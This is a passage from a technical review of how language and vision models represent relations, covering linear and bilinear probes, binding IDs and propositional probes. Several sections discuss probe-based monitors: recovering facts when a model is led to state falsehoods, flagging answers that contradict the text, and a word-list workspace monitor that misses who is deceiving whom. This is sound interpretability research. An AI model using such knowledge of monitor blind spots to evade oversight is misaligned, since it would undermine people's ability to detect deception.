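The main test measures *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which the map's top next-token prediction matches the full model's. A faithful prediction need not be true, although the test used only facts that GPT-J had answered correctly. The test also checks only the first token of the object, which caused problems later.

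A faithful map might still describe information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took o′, the final activation for the guitarist Cat Stevens, and computed

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They inverted only W's strongest directions, because a full inverse would have amplified noise in the directions that W shrinks almost to zero. They then added Δs to Miles Davis's activation, let the model finish, and counted the edit as a success if the model's top prediction became "guitar".

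### Which relations passed

The test set had 47 relations: 26 factual ones, and others about common sense, word forms and social stereotypes. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt, which made little difference:

| Relation (GPT-J) | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
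| country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| athlete to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 59% for predictions. I don't read this as extra evidence of linearity, because an edit is the easier test.

 The model's own later layers turn the altered activation into an answer, whereas a prediction has to do without them.

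No linear method exceeded 6% in mapping companies to their chief executives, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. Most of the worst-scoring relations had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model decodes these relations nonlinearly, perhaps because there are too many names to encode linearly at one layer.

Their test can't establish that much. An average of eight Jacobians may miss a linear map that exists, and so may the ordinary regression they tried, which also had only eight examples. The model may also retrieve the chief executive's name only at a later token, in which case the name is missing from the company's activation and a nonlinear probe there would fail too.

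### What the matrix and the constant contribute

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the two parts of the map separately. They applied the Jacobian method to word pairs from a standard analogy test, again in GPT-J, and compared the full map with W·s alone:

| Relations | W·s alone | Full map |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations (word forms) | 90% | 95% |
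| All other relations | 40% | 61% |

Word forms hardly need the constant b, but other relations often do. In Llama-7b, across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W·s alone was 56% faithful for plurals and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, W·s alone was 19% faithful and the full map 70%, while adding b to the subject's activation reached 45%. Much of the map's success with colours may therefore come from b making colour words more likely whatever the subject. Xia and Kalita ran no causal test, so their result concerns prediction only.

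Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a more striking division in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and built one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. When they kept its constant but replaced its subject term, β·W·s, with the one from the largest-city map, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none. So the constant seems to select the relation, while the subject term carries information about the country that works for both relations.

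### Many facts in one vector

We would expect this division if the activation at "France" held many facts about France at once and the rest of the prompt selected one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a small transformer can work this way. In its construction, every possible answer has a code of +1s and −1s, and a subject's vector consists of the codes of its answers placed end to end, one per relation.

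An MLP then has to keep the block for the requested relation and delete the others. For one entry v of a block, it computes

ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f)

The relation token sets f to 0 for the requested block, so the formula returns v there. It sets f to at least 2 for all other blocks. Because v is always +1 or −1, both inputs are then negative and the formula returns 0.

Selecting among relations is nonlinear in this construction, but once the relation is fixed, a matrix can get from subject to object just by copying one block. This would explain how a linear map can approximate a nonlinear model so well. The construction is also compact, since the vector's length grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

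Trained networks behaved similarly. They were one-layer transformers trained on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, each a random one-to-one pairing. When the networks could learn their subject vectors, a separate linear map for each relation recovered the answers for held-out subjects almost perfectly. Networks whose subject vectors were frozen at random values also memorised every fact if they were large enough, but linear readout from those vectors was at chance because the facts were all stored in later weights. Two models can therefore give identical answers even though a linear map can recover those answers from the subject vectors in only one of them.

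Networks that were too small made errors that fit the same account. One network got 59% of facts right, and in 84% of its mistakes it gave the correct answer for a different relation of the same subject, as if it had selected the wrong block.

### More examples, fitted maps

The same work also tested five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a dataset of 42 relations and 4,610 entities (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages). Its method differed from the 2023 method in two main ways. It fitted each map to a large sample of subjects instead of averaging a few Jacobians, and it mapped directly to the output vector of the answer's first token.

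For subjects outside the fitting data, the linear map from the best layer ranked the right token first out of the whole vocabulary for 58–66% of facts about people, 47–59% about companies and 33–46% about films, depending on the model. These scores are not comparable with faithfulness, because they measure agreement with the true answer and so count against the map any facts that the model itself gets wrong. A second test used only Wikipedia facts for which the right token was among the model's top three predictions. Linear maps got 53–55% of these right in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

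Some of this success comes from the names, since a French-looking name suggests a French birthplace. For people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average score when a right answer ranked first scores 1, second ½, and so on) was already 0.44 before any layer had processed the name. It rose to 0.69 at the best layer, so the layers also add facts that can be read out linearly.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* presents these results as linear encoding that the earlier method missed. But the 42 relations do not include chief executives or parents, so the results do not overturn the worst failures of 2023. The results also come from probing alone, because the paper ran causal tests only on the small synthetic networks.

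*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* compared the two approaches directly. For each sentence, the researchers asked the model a question, such as what tense the sentence was in, and recorded its probabilities for the allowed answers. They then fitted a linear probe to reproduce those probabilities from the activation for the sentence alone. The fitting minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities were from the model's.

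For tense and truth, the fitted probe matched the model's top answer with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.90 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The Jacobian method came close only on truth. Prompts may explain part of the gap, because the Jacobian method needed a different template, and with that template the models sometimes favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. Tense and truth are properties of sentences, so the comparison is evidence about the Jacobian method but provides little evidence about facts linking two entities.

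### What makes a relation easy

The method's flaws alone don't explain why it succeeds on capitals and fails on parents. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% faithfulness for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference depended less on the relation than on what was already prominent in the subject's activation.

To test this, they built a readout without using the relation. They put entities of one type into the prompt "X is known for", averaged the Jacobians, and applied the result to each subject's activation to rank the whole vocabulary. Then they recorded how high the model's answer to the actual question, such as the name of the capital, ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, one of the six, decoding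 the activation with the model's output vectors predicted faithfulness better (0.79 against 0.66).

The score was least accurate at the extremes. Maps for a landmark's continent were more faithful than it predicted, probably because there are so few continents. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives were less faithful than predicted. Almost every subject in these relations has its own answer, so eight examples contain almost none of the names the map later has to produce. That can't fully explain the result, because a linear map could read the one-to-one pairings that the synthetic networks learned, although those maps had far more examples and each possible answer also occurred under the other relations.

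Some of the apparent differences between relations come from faults in the data. For a person's university, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without any information about where someone studied. Ambiguous names can instead lower a score for reasons unrelated to linearity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the readout ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, apparently because the model had confused him with the rabbi Henry Sobel.

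Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, probed for the relation instead of the object. They showed four models a sentence with both names blanked out, had them fill in the blanks, and probed just before the second name. A linear probe worked best on the separate contributions of individual attention heads. With five candidate relations, its accuracy was 90–91%, compared with 75–87% for a probe on the undivided activation at the same point.

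With 16 candidates, average F1 fell to 67–72%, and scores varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Probes were less precise for relations with many possible objects and for relations whose entity pairs tend to have other relations too. Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations between the same two entities may be active at once and overlap, but their evidence is correlational. The sentence also describes the relation in words, so this task tests reading at least as much as stored knowledge.

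### Scoring a pair

All the maps so far start with the subject and predict the object. A bilinear probe takes both and scores whether they belong together:

score = sᵀ·M·o

with one matrix M per relation. This is less of a departure than it may seem. Ranking objects by their dot product with W·s + b gives each one the score sᵀWᵀo + b·o, which is a bilinear score with M = Wᵀ plus a term for the object alone. If the object is always Paris, the bilinear score is also just a linear probe on s, with weights M·o.

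The two forms differ more when a relation runs in both directions. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, the transposed matrix scores the inverse relation without further fitting. A map from city to country can't be inverted, because many cities share a country.

This matters for the *reversal curse*, the tendency of a model trained on "A is the parent of B" to fail at "B is the child of A". *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied it in 206-million-parameter models trained from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data did not state who anyone's father or mother was, though the models could infer this from facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

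Every model learned its training facts perfectly. With weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), all the models failed on the missing parents. With stronger weight decay, some models still failed, but others got nearly all the missing parents right. Kim and colleagues then probed one successful model and one failed model. In the successful model, a bilinear probe peaked above 95% in the middle layers, while the linear map stayed near or below the 33% that a probe could get by recognising the family name alone. In the failed model, no probe found a consistent structure.

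The matrices from the successful model also behaved like relations. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a score for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a score for "father". Editing one fact in a model with this structure also changed the reverse fact.

However, the comparison between probes is uneven, because Kim and colleagues fitted the bilinear matrices on 1,250 people but took each linear map from Jacobians at ten examples. They chose ten after also trying 100 and 500, so more Jacobians would probably not have helped, but a fitted linear map might have. The study is therefore weaker evidence that linear maps cannot express family relations than that the two models store facts differently.

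Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, argue for using bilinear scores to probe relations between word meanings. Many earlier probes joined the two words' activations into one long vector. A linear probe on that vector only adds up separate contributions from the two words, so it can't detect whether the words match, and more flexible probes may memorise words. Cao and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which a probe for "is a kind of" scored above 90% when one of the two words had appeared in the probe's training data and below 60% when both were new.

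Their own experiments covered six relations. Models encoded the properties of asymmetric relations, such as part and whole, only moderately well, and those of the symmetric relations, synonymy and antonymy, less well. Synonymy is the closest of these to a match, since it holds when two words have the same meaning.

### Model, method or relation

The method explains a good part of the failures. Fitting maps revealed linear structure that averaging Jacobians did not, and first-token scoring distorted several results. The model's training matters too, as the frozen vectors and the invented families show. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found higher faithfulness for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together in more training documents (correlation 0.46).

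But the relations themselves also seem to differ, or at least the way people write about them does. Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J's ranking of relations by faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2-XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's. A quirk of one model could not explain this agreement, but a flaw in the method used on all three could.

These studies don't establish that any stored fact is encoded nonlinearly. Direct evidence would be a nonlinear probe that recovers the chief executive from a company's activation where a well-fitted linear probe fails, but none of the studies compared the two kinds of probe this way.

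Linear readout works at least partly for most other stored facts, but it treats the object as an attribute of the subject, so we can learn little from it about mismatches. The reversal curse suggests that models often store facts this way too, with the object as an attribute of the subject.

Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and led the model to repeat it. The model ranked the true answer first in only 2–3% of cases, but a linear map applied to its activation at the subject ("England" in this example) did so in 54–63%. The map could therefore often recover the stored fact even when the model was writing something else. To flag the contradiction, a monitor would still have to compare "London" with "Oslo" itself, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-J represents that comparison anywhere.

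## Binding: which attribute belongs to which entity in a text

A text about a green square and a blue circle mentions four concepts. If a model stored it as a plain sum of their vectors,

h = green + square + blue + circle

then a text about a blue square and a green circle would produce exactly the same h, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell the two texts apart. This is the *binding problem*, and vision models face it too when they combine image patches.

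A transformer has an advantage because it keeps a separate activation for each token. But the activations at "green" and "square" still need to share something that those at "blue" and "circle" lack. Otherwise, nothing in the activations would favour green over blue when the model later has to name the square's colour.

### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A question about Bob should then get the answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, called a *binding ID*, and adds it to the activations at both members of the pair:

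activation at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g encode the content, while b(k) and c(k) are tags that mark the pair's number. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag is paired with Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags without swapping the countries. They took the activation at the second country minus the activation at the first and averaged the difference over 500 texts. Since the countries varied from text to text, their content averaged out and left c(2) − c(1). Adding this vector to the first country and subtracting it from the second should make the model believe that Alice lives in Bangkok. They did the same for the names, and measured how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original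 answers:

| Change to the activations | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one side reverses the answers and swapping both sides restores them, so the answer depends on whether the two tags match.

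The tags also work outside the task they come from. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three people, where chance accuracy is 0.33. Tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random vectors gave 0.31. Tags from short biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave only 0.47. Every sufficiently large model they tried from the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs, but on one question-answering task a model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

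### Order along a line

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the tag is largely a position in a sequence. Each text listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning for example "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". The researchers collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box names and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned the boxes.

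Moving Box Z's activation along this direction changed the model's answer about what the box contained. One step gave "stone", the content of the second box, and two steps gave "map", the content of the third. In one example, six successive steps gave "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", repeating one object and skipping another. Dai and colleagues attribute these errors to each place in the order covering a range of values, so that a fixed step can fall short of the next range or overshoot it. They also argue that the direction tracks order rather than token position, using texts in which filler words change the positions but not the order.

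*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models use order to retrieve an item, but also use the identity of its partner and a direct pointer to the item itself. Still, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats binding IDs and ordering as the core of how models keep track of entities in a text.

### Attention as the comparison

The architecture already contains a way to compare tags. When a later token gathers information from an earlier one, an attention head turns the later activation into a *query* and the earlier one into a *key*, and takes their dot product. Leaving out scaling and position terms, the result is

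score = (W_Q·h_later)·(W_K·h_earlier) = h_laterᵀ·M·h_earlier

with M = W_QᵀW_K. This has the same form as the bilinear probe for stored facts. If M responds to tags, a token that carries Bob's tag will attend to "Thailand" and copy what it needs from there. Feng and Steinhardt suggested this as a guess. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, have since traced a small circuit of attention heads that handles pairings that change in the course of a text. In Gemma models the binding signal appears in both queries and keys, and in Llama models mainly in the keys.

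So a model can answer questions about Bob even if no activation encoded "Bob goes with Thailand" before the question. It only needs one tag on Bob and one on Thailand that an attention head can match when the question comes.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced such a retrieval from start to finish in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers using two *lookbacks*. In each, it copies a tag to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to useful information. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the information forward.

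1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the characters and objects contain their order tags, such as "second character" for Carla.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" contains copies of the tags for Carla and the cup, along with a tag of its own, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their tags reach the final token by about layer 34. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the tag "second drink".
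4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token contains this tag without the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses the tag to fetch the word.

The best evidence for step 4 comes from patching the final token's activation from a second story into the original. The second story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so its correct answer was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. We would expect this if the patch carried only the tag "first drink".

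Some stories also state that Bob can see what Carla does, so Bob should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from such a story into one where Bob could not see Carla. Up to layer 23, patching the sentence about seeing was enough to make the model answer as if Bob knew about the coffee. After layer 31, patching the question was enough. Between those layers, both patches were needed, apparently because the two halves of the match were at different tokens and replacing only one broke the match.

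The beliefs in this experiment belong to characters in a story, so the result does not locate the model's own beliefs. The experiments also used only stories that the model answered correctly, 80 for each test. Still, they make it less likely that a model gathers every pairing in a text into one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It used probes to look in the final token's activation for the contents of all boxes after a series of changes, and found no consistent record of them in Llama-3.1-70B.

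### Propositional probes

A monitor can imitate this two-stage process. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, first ran linear probes over every token to find names, countries, occupations and foods. They then joined each attribute to the name with the most similar tag, which gave statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The similarity between tokens s and t was

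d(s, t) = h_sᵀ·U·S²·Uᵀ·h_t

where U holds 50 directions, out of 5,120 dimensions in the model (Tulu-2-13b), and S holds a weight for each.

To find U, they took a text with two people and two countries and moved each pair of tags to its midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then pushed the two names apart along a direction x, and the two countries apart along a direction y, and measured the average probability of the right answers:

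F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀ·H·y

If y is zero, the two countries have identical tags, so the model can't tell which name goes with which country and F stays at ½ whatever x is. H therefore appears only when x and y change together, as the mixed second derivative of F. The 50 strongest directions of H form the *binding subspace*.

Each test text described two people with three attributes each. Feng and colleagues fitted the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on those, on short stories, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The Jaccard index in the table is the number of correct statements found, divided by the number of distinct statements in the probe's list and the true list combined:

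| Test texts | Linear probes for names and attributes (exact match) | Full method (Jaccard) | Random subspace (Jaccard) | Asking the model (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| stories | 0.85–0.99 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.58–0.92 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The random-subspace column shows how much binding contributes to the score. A method that reads all six attributes correctly but assigns three of them to the wrong person scores 0.33, because its list and the true list share three of nine distinct statements. On the templates, linear probes read the names and attributes almost perfectly, but pairing them using a random subspace was no better than guessing.

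The method also worked when the model's answers did not reflect the text. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, the model's answers scored 0.49, while the probes stayed at 0.99. After fine-tuning made the model answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, its answers scored 0.00 and the probes scored 0.68. A monitor could flag such cases by comparing the decoded statements with the model's answers.

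The method has two serious limits. In texts with three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping activations within the same 50 directions did exchange their attributes. The probes can also find only values from the lists they were fitted on. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the method therefore cannot find propositions nobody anticipated.

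### A grid of cells

Most of these texts give each entity one attribute, or one of each kind. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) looked at longer texts in which one person can have several attributes of the same kind. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each attribute gets two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, both in order of introduction. Berlin is (2, 2) because it is the attribute for the second person's second relation.

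The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict each attribute's two numbers from the activation at that attribute. They used partial least squares, which looks for the few directions most related to the target. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions from a middle layer were enough for a near-perfect fit. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the top two directions, with entities ordered along one axis and relations along the other. As a control, the researchers also fitted regressions on shuffled labels.

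The grid also affects the model's answers. Dai and colleagues gave the model one example and a query, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so it had to work out the relation from the example. When they moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" peaked in Berlin's own cell and decreased towards the neighbouring cells. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

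It is less clear how well the grid generalizes to new material. A regression fitted on texts about one topic often predicted the numbers poorly on texts about another. It did better after the researchers shifted the new activations by the average difference between the two topics, which they took as a sign of shared structure. But they computed a separate shift for each cell from labelled examples, which would align the cells' averages even if the two grids were unrelated. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents, the numbers were easier to recover for documents that closely resembled the training texts.

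For a comparison with the binding subspace, they reused a test of gender bias from the earlier study, in the same model. One text states that the nurse lives in Singapore, the CEO in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The question is whether a method links "female" to the CEO, against the stereotype:

| Method | Accuracy, text fits stereotype | Accuracy, text contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
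| asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| similarity in the binding subspace | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| entity number, read linearly | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Dai and colleagues estimated the first two rows from a bar chart in the earlier study. The comparison also favours the new method, because they fitted its regression on the test's sentence template with different occupations, whereas the binding subspace came from other kinds of text. The 0.94 is good evidence that the model tracks the right pairing despite the stereotype, but weaker evidence that the new method is better.

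### Reading a tag and reading a relation

In the last row of that table, the regression recovers the number 2 at the token "female". Concluding that the CEO is female also requires knowing that the CEO was the second person mentioned, and that information comes from a different token, so this result alone doesn't show that binding can be read out linearly.

The difference is easy to state for two people. Let n be +1 if Alice is the first person in the text and −1 if Alice is the second. Let p be +1 if "Paris" carries the first tag and −1 if it carries the second. Then

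Alice lives in Paris exactly when n·p = +1

Both n and p are linearly decodable, each at its own token. Their product indicates whether the two features match, so the four-case proof shows that a linear probe cannot read it from n and p alone, but a bilinear probe or an attention head can.

If Alice comes first in every text, the relation reduces to the attribute p, as it did with the bridges. A study of binding therefore has to vary the order in which the entities appear.

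The relation itself may still be linearly readable. By the time a model reaches "Paris", attention could have copied Alice's identity there, and a probe might find it. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments show only that the model's answers didn't depend on such a copy in their tasks. Researchers have to test case by case whether the result of a binding ends up in one vector.

### Who did what to whom

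One such case is the role a person plays in a sentence. In "the doctor treated the lawyer", the doctor is the agent, who acts, and the lawyer is the patient, who is acted on. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Bag of Concepts?* whether probes could read these roles from a single activation in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

They were mainly interested in a possible monitoring tool. Earlier in 2026, other researchers had described a "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the activation that a monitor can read as a list of words. To produce the list, a lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction, chosen because moving the activation along it tends to make the model more likely to output that word. A list with "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" would be worrying, but it looks the same whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to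 deceive the model.

The test set had 2,400 sentences per model about three pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse. They came in groups of four, in which the same person was agent or patient and came first or second, so that word order could not give the role away. At the end of the sentence, linear probes reached these accuracies, with chance at 0.50:

| Activation the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
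|---|---|---|---|
| whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| everything outside the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| random subspace as large as the workspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| workspace only | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

In the first row, a linear probe reads a relation almost perfectly from one vector. The score in the last row is barely above chance and below that of the random subspace, so the small size of the workspace does not explain the low score. Nonlinear encoding doesn't seem to explain it either. A quadratic probe on the workspace, at the token for the person, scored 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B, again below the random subspace. Changing the penalty on large weights did not close the gap.

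The near-perfect scores hold only for pairs of people that the probe had seen in training. On a new pair, a probe on the whole activation at the end of the sentence scored 0.283, well below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the probing setup. At the token for the person, it scored 0.594 to 0.644. We would expect weak transfer if models stored roles as r = Ax + By, as in the example with the duck and the capybara. "Doctor as agent" would then have its own direction, A·(doctor), which need not resemble the one for "driver as agent". A score below chance needs some further explanation. The transfer scores are also noisy. On Qwen, a random subspace scored 0.713, higher than the 0.594 for the whole activation, even though the subspace cannot contain more information.

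Dawlah and colleagues then tested whether the models use the workspace for binding. They pushed activations along a direction fitted to change which person the model names as agent. On Gemma-3-12B, this shifted the log-odds of naming the target person by +0.94 or −0.99, depending on the direction of the push, while a random push shifted them by −0.01. But a push that changed the binding should have a different effect when the person is the agent than when the person is the patient. The difference was no larger than for an equally strong push for someone who did not appear in the sentence. This negative result is hard to interpret because a separate check on the editing method, exchanging one person for another, failed in all three models. The edits may have been too weak.

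Removing the ten most active workspace directions at the token for the person cut Gemma-3-27B-IT's role accuracy from 0.990 to 0.740. After allowing for the damage to a simple recall task, the loss specific to binding was 27.5% of the original margin, compared with 0.6% for random directions. Qwen showed almost no loss. Gemma-3-12B had a loss of 27.3%, compared with 10.1% for random directions, but Dawlah and colleagues did not count this result because the recall task was not equally difficult for that model. So the workspace may matter for binding in more than one of the three models, even though no probe could read the roles from it. The probe results are the relevant ones for a monitor, and they suggest that the word list would miss who is deceiving whom.

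### Labels in a decision task

Dawlah and colleagues found a relation that was easy to read from the whole activation. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) seemed at first to show the reverse, that single quantities were easy to read and pairings were not.

Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it small mazes written as rules. Action A or B leads to a first state with an arbitrary name, that state leads to another, and each route ends in a reward. The model had to choose A or B, and Sion recorded the activation just before the answer. The aim was to find out whether it contained the route the model did *not* choose, and in particular the second state on that route. The probe gave each of six candidate names a score

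score(name) = zᵀ·U·Vᵀ·e(name)

where z is the activation before the answer and e(name) is the average input vector for the name's tokens, before the model has processed any context. A pair of related mazes counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. On a sealed test set of 293 pairs, with the analysis fixed in advance, it got 0.020 right. Independent guessing would give about 0.028. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, with no activations, reached 0.195.

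In follow-up work on the development data, Sion found that linear probes could read the model's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 and the difference between the rewards with about 0.93. The bilinear probe was near chance, even for names that the prompt directly linked to an action. This was largely because of its input, e(name), which differed from the linear probes' input, so the gap is not clear evidence that relations are harder to read than attributes. When Sion replaced e(name) with the model's own activation at the name in the prompt, the bilinear probe's accuracy for the first state on the chosen route rose to about 0.96.

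The binding experiments suggest why. An input vector taken out of context identifies the name but has no tag, so the probe had nothing to match z against. The name's activation in context can have a tag, but it can also contain enough information to make z unnecessary. In some settings, a control given only the chosen letter and the names' activations, without z, identified the first state perfectly, apparently because the name's activation already showed which route the name belonged to and where.

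A probe could also use a shortcut to identify the second state on the unchosen route. Only two states were possible at that depth, so it could find the chosen one and pick the other. This strategy had an accuracy of 0.818 on pairs, compared with 0.688 for the probe itself. Sion therefore built new mazes in which the unchosen route forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each maze had two versions, with the branches swapped between them. In one condition, the rules that differed came after the candidate names, so the names' activations were bit-for-bit identical in both versions. A probe that relied only on the names and the choice could not score above 0.5.

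This time Sion first checked that the probe could read anything. From twelve candidates, the probe picked the first state on the chosen route with an accuracy of 0.886, and that route's continuation with 0.756. For the unchosen route it scored 0.521, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.18). When the differing rules came before the names, so that the names' activations could reflect them, the score was 0.703. In that condition, a probe on the names alone scored 0.445, and the best control without an interaction between z and the names' activations scored 0.517, so the extra accuracy seems to come from comparing the two. Sion ran this last comparison after seeing the data and did not repeat it on a fresh test set.

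## Sameness and spatial relations between two objects

Photographs and board games are useful for comparing linear readout with readout from pairs of activations, because researchers know exactly which objects are present and where they are. The best-known results seem to conflict. In one study of image models, probes needed products of two activations to detect sameness well. In another, a single direction represented "same", and adding directions of this kind changed the model's later judgement.

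### Two patches of one object

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, keeps an activation for each patch, and uses attention to move information between them, much as a language model does with text. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the activations at two patches can be used to tell whether both lie on the same object. They worked mainly with DINOv2, a family of models trained on unlabelled images, and took the correct answers from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled object outlines.

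They compared five probes. If x and y are the activations at the two patches, the scores are as follows, leaving out a final step that turns some of them into probabilities:

| Probe | Score | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| linear | w·x + w·y + b | a separate contribution from each patch |
| diagonal quadratic | Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b | products of corresponding entries |
| full quadratic | xᵀ·W·y + b | products of any two entries |
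| object class | p·q | predicted class of each patch (car, tree and so on) |
| object identity | p·q | predicted individual object for each patch |

In the last two rows, p and q are lists of probabilities that a first probe assigns to each patch separately.

In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe outperformed the other probes from the middle layers onwards, with a peak accuracy of 90.2% in layer 18 of 24. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. A threshold on the distance between the two activations gave 77.2%. The diagonal probe beat the linear one but not the full one, so the relevant information seems to be spread over many combinations of entries.

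The full quadratic probe did less well on models with other kinds of training:

| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| trained on ImageNet class labels | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE (trained to fill in missing patches) | 76.3 | 0.13 |

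Li and colleagues take the gap between the linear and quadratic probes as a sign that the model represents sameness quadratically. But their linear probe would have failed whatever the model stored. Take patches a₁ and a₂ from one object and b₁ and b₂ from another. The linear probe gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers up, so

score(a₁, a₂) + score(b₁, b₂) = score(a₁, b₁) + score(a₂, b₂)

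because both sides contain the same four patches. The two same-object pairs therefore can't both score above the threshold while the two different-object pairs score below it. This is the four-case proof again, and it needs no assumption about the activations. A linear probe could still do somewhat better than 72.6% by recognising patches of walls or sky, which share an object with much of the image.

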